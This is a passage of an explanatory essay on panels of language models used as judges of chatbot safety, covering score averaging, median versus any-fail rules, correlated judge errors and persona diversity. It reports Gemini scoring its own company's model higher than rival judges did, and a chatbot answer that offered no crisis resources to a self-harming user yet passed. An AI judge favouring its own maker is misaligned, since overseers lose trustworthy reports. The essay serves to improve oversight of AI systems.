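In one conversation, a user who was thinking of self-harm was holding blades. The chatbot responded warmly but neither offered crisis resources nor involved a parent who was present. Gemini, one of the three judges, gave it 5 out of 5 for both empathy and crisis handling. The judges' average for crisis handling was above 3, so the response passed, since only scores below 2.5 counted as failures. Averaging can let a dangerous answer pass even when two of the three judges fail it, because scores of 2, 2 and 5 average 3.

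Gemini also scored answers from Google's own model 0.99 points higher than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman call a self-preference premium. But based on their published averages, Gemini scored other companies' answers about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, which leaves roughly 0.4 points for self-preference. That estimate is approximate because scores near the maximum of 5 have little room to rise.

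Any conclusion about who was right should be cautious, because the human standard was a single psychologist who had helped design the test and scored only about 11 crisis responses, and because Keeman and Keeman were introducing a judge of their own. However, the large differences in failure rates don't depend on the psychologist. The three judges agreed well on whether a conversation contained a crisis, so they disagreed mainly about how well the chatbot had handled it.

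A company could send an answer to a human whenever any judge reports a serious failure, and average the judges' scores only for less important qualities. Taking the median instead would limit the influence of one extreme judge, but it could also discount a judge that is right. In *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), using the median of five models' scores limited the effect of one model that gave inflated harm scores. It also meant that warnings from the model most sensitive to privacy problems rarely affected the result.

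A model's leniency isn't fixed, either. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge in Afrasyab's study, but in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) it was among the strictest on borderline answers. In the same 2026 paper, replacing a basic prompt with a long one that included examples cut the rate of lenient verdicts from 81% to 52%. A company that pairs a strict judge with a lenient one for balance should therefore check that the two still differ on its own task.

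### Can a persona replace a different person?

Telling a model to adopt a character, or persona, doesn't give it new knowledge. A model told to be anxious may just call more answers unsafe, including harmless ones.

Copies of one model also make very similar errors before they are given personas. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of .68 when the same model answers repeatedly, .52 for different models from one family and .47 for models from different families. By the formula above, five runs of one model are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges, and five models from different families to about 1.7. Personas would have to reduce the correlation from .68 to .47 just to match a panel of models from different families.

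Giving models personas can make their errors less alike. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), where models judged which stories were similar, one group of personas had an error correlation of .39, compared with .46 for another. The first group's members were less accurate individually but more accurate by majority vote, so variety outweighed the loss of skill. But the personas represented different viewpoints, such as those of experts and lay readers, and stories allow more than one sensible reading, so the result may not apply to questions with one right answer, such as whether a dose is lethal.

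Results for tasks closer to safety review are mixed. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that giving models political personas barely changed their average accuracy at recognising harmful content. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) gave small models personas that differed in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.35 percentage points in teams of equals and 0.3 points in teams with a leader. On the hate-speech task, though, personas seem to have helped teams of equals and hurt teams with a leader.

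In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models assigned low agreeableness matched human judgements of search results better than models with no assigned personality. This result is about the level of a trait, not the diversity of personalities. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that personality prompts significantly altered GPT-4.1's results on tests of both capability and safety, so a persona may make a judge worse at the task as well as change its outlook.

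It is also hard to know whether a model has adopted a personality. In TraitMix, agents' assigned traits correlated with their questionnaire scores at .93 on average. But Bin Tareaf points out that a model can give the expected answers to an extraversion questionnaire because its instructions say it is extraverted. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores, unlike people's, varied widely between repeated tests and changed with the wording of the input.

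Traits can also overlap. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a model rated texts without being told which persona had written them. It gave the neurotic persona 6.67 out of 7 for conscientiousness, and the persona designed to be conscientious 6.50. The neurotic persona kept double-checking its work, so a panel containing both might have less variety than its designer intended.

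Wang and colleagues also let agents choose a partner from six candidates who differed only in personality. Agents without a personality of their own picked the conscientious candidate 69% of the time, and no agent picked the agreeable one in any of 375 trials. A company that lets an AI system assemble its own review panel may therefore get several reviewers of the same type.

People with different temperaments also differ in education, work and life experience, whereas personas on one model share all their training. An experiment with mixed personas therefore wouldn't show whether mixed human panels work. It is still worth running for companies that use model judges. They could give the same answers, with known faults, to a panel of personas and to an equal number of copies of the model without personas, then compare which faults each panel misses.
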